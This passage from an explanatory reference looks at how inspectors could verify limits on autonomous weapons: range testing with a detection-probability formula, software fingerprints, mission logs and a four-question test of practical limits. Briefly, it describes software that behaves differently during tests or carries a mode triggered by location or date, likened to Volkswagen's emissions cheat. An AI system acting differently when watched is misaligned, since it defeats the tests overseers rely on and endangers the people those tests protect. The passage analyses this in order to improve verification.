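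### What an inspector can and cannot see

A drone's visible parts, such as its radio or cable spool, don't show whether its software will choose a target when the link drops.

Nuclear inspectors have had an easier task than inspectors of autonomous weapons would. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and experts from either side could check the reading. Researchers are trying to work out what a neural network does by examining its internal structure, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept. Access to the software would therefore help less than it seems, because an inspector might read the code that starts a search and still not know what the network would accept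 as a tank.

Testers can avoid that problem by cutting the link on a range with suitable targets in view. If the weapon chooses its own target in a share *q* of such cases, the chance that *n* independent trials expose this at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 5 per cent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 64 per cent in 20 trials and 95 per cent in 60. The formula fails if the weapon behaves differently during tests. A mode that switches on only inside certain coordinates, or after a certain date, would not appear in a thousand trials held elsewhere or earlier. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, and it took years for anyone to prove it.

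Even an honest test applies only to the software that the testers saw. To check whether other weapons carry the same software, inspectors could use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. They could record the fingerprint of the tested version and compare it with the fingerprints of weapons picked at random from a depot, without reading the source code. But they would need to be sure that each weapon was reporting its real contents. Every legitimate update would also change the fingerprint and require new tests, and a force at war may update its drones every week.

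Investigators could learn a good deal about a particular attack without recovering the drone, because two useful records stay on the ground. The mission file shows whether planners loaded coordinates or a type of target. The control station's log shows when the operator last marked something and when the link failed. If a drone hits a gun eight seconds after an operator marked it, terminal guidance is the likely explanation. If it hits something 12 minutes after losing contact, and its mission file contains only a target type, software almost certainly chose the target.

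However, the weapon's owner keeps these records and can alter or withhold them. The army could deposit a fingerprint of each mission file with a neutral body before launch, which would expose later changes without revealing the plan. It wouldn't expose a file that was false from the start, and nobody can force a government at war to open its records. Commercial suppliers have a similar problem with access. The military edition of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, according to the California court, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

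These methods suit an armed force checking its own weapons or those it buys, and they could also work between allies. To use them, enemies would have to give each other more access than any government has offered in Geneva, so a treaty would have to rely more on limits that outsiders can observe.

### A test for practical limits

Four questions help to decide how much weight a rule can put on a practical limit. The test is this reference's own synthesis and doesn't come from any treaty or government. Is the limit physical, or does it exist only in software? Would removing it cost much? Can an outsider observe it? And can an enemy exploit it? The table applies them to the link, the fixed route and onboard sensing:

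| Limit | Physical or software? | Costly to remove? | Observable? | Safe from enemy exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link: the weapon attacks only while an operator can reach it | The loss of contact is physical; holding fire afterwards is software | No, if the weapon already has a camera and a processor | The radio or cable is; what happens after link loss needs a test | No; jamming protects the target |
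| Fixed route: the weapon strikes only coordinates loaded before launch | Physical if it has no sensor that could find a target; otherwise software | Somewhat, if it needs new parts; no, if it needs only an update | A missing camera is; what else a navigation camera can do is not | Partly; an enemy can move the target or falsify the weapon's position |
| Onboard sensing: the weapon recognises only some objects in some conditions | Both; fog and pixels are physical, training is software | Often not; new training images may be enough | The sensor is; its accuracy needs many tests | No; camouflage and decoys can mislead it |

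None of the three limits meets every criterion. Poor recognition is the weakest, because an update may remove the restraint for a government that relies on it instead of a rule. A fixed route is the strongest, but only if the weapon has no sensor that can find targets. Fewer long-range drones meet that condition as they acquire cameras to navigate without satellites.

A rule that a weapon must hold fire when it loses contact is among the easiest to test, but it also lets an enemy disarm the weapon by cutting its communications link. As with Oktenli's recovery rule, that drawback is easier to accept near a town than in air defence.

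Battery life meets more of the test's criteria than any of these limits. A drone whose battery lasts 30 minutes can't search for six hours, whatever its software does. An inspector can measure the battery, and a larger one leaves less weight for the warhead. An enemy can gain little from the limit except by hiding until the battery runs out. But the limit doesn't restrict what the drone attacks before then, and at 100 kilometres an hour it can fly 50 kilometres in 30 minutes.
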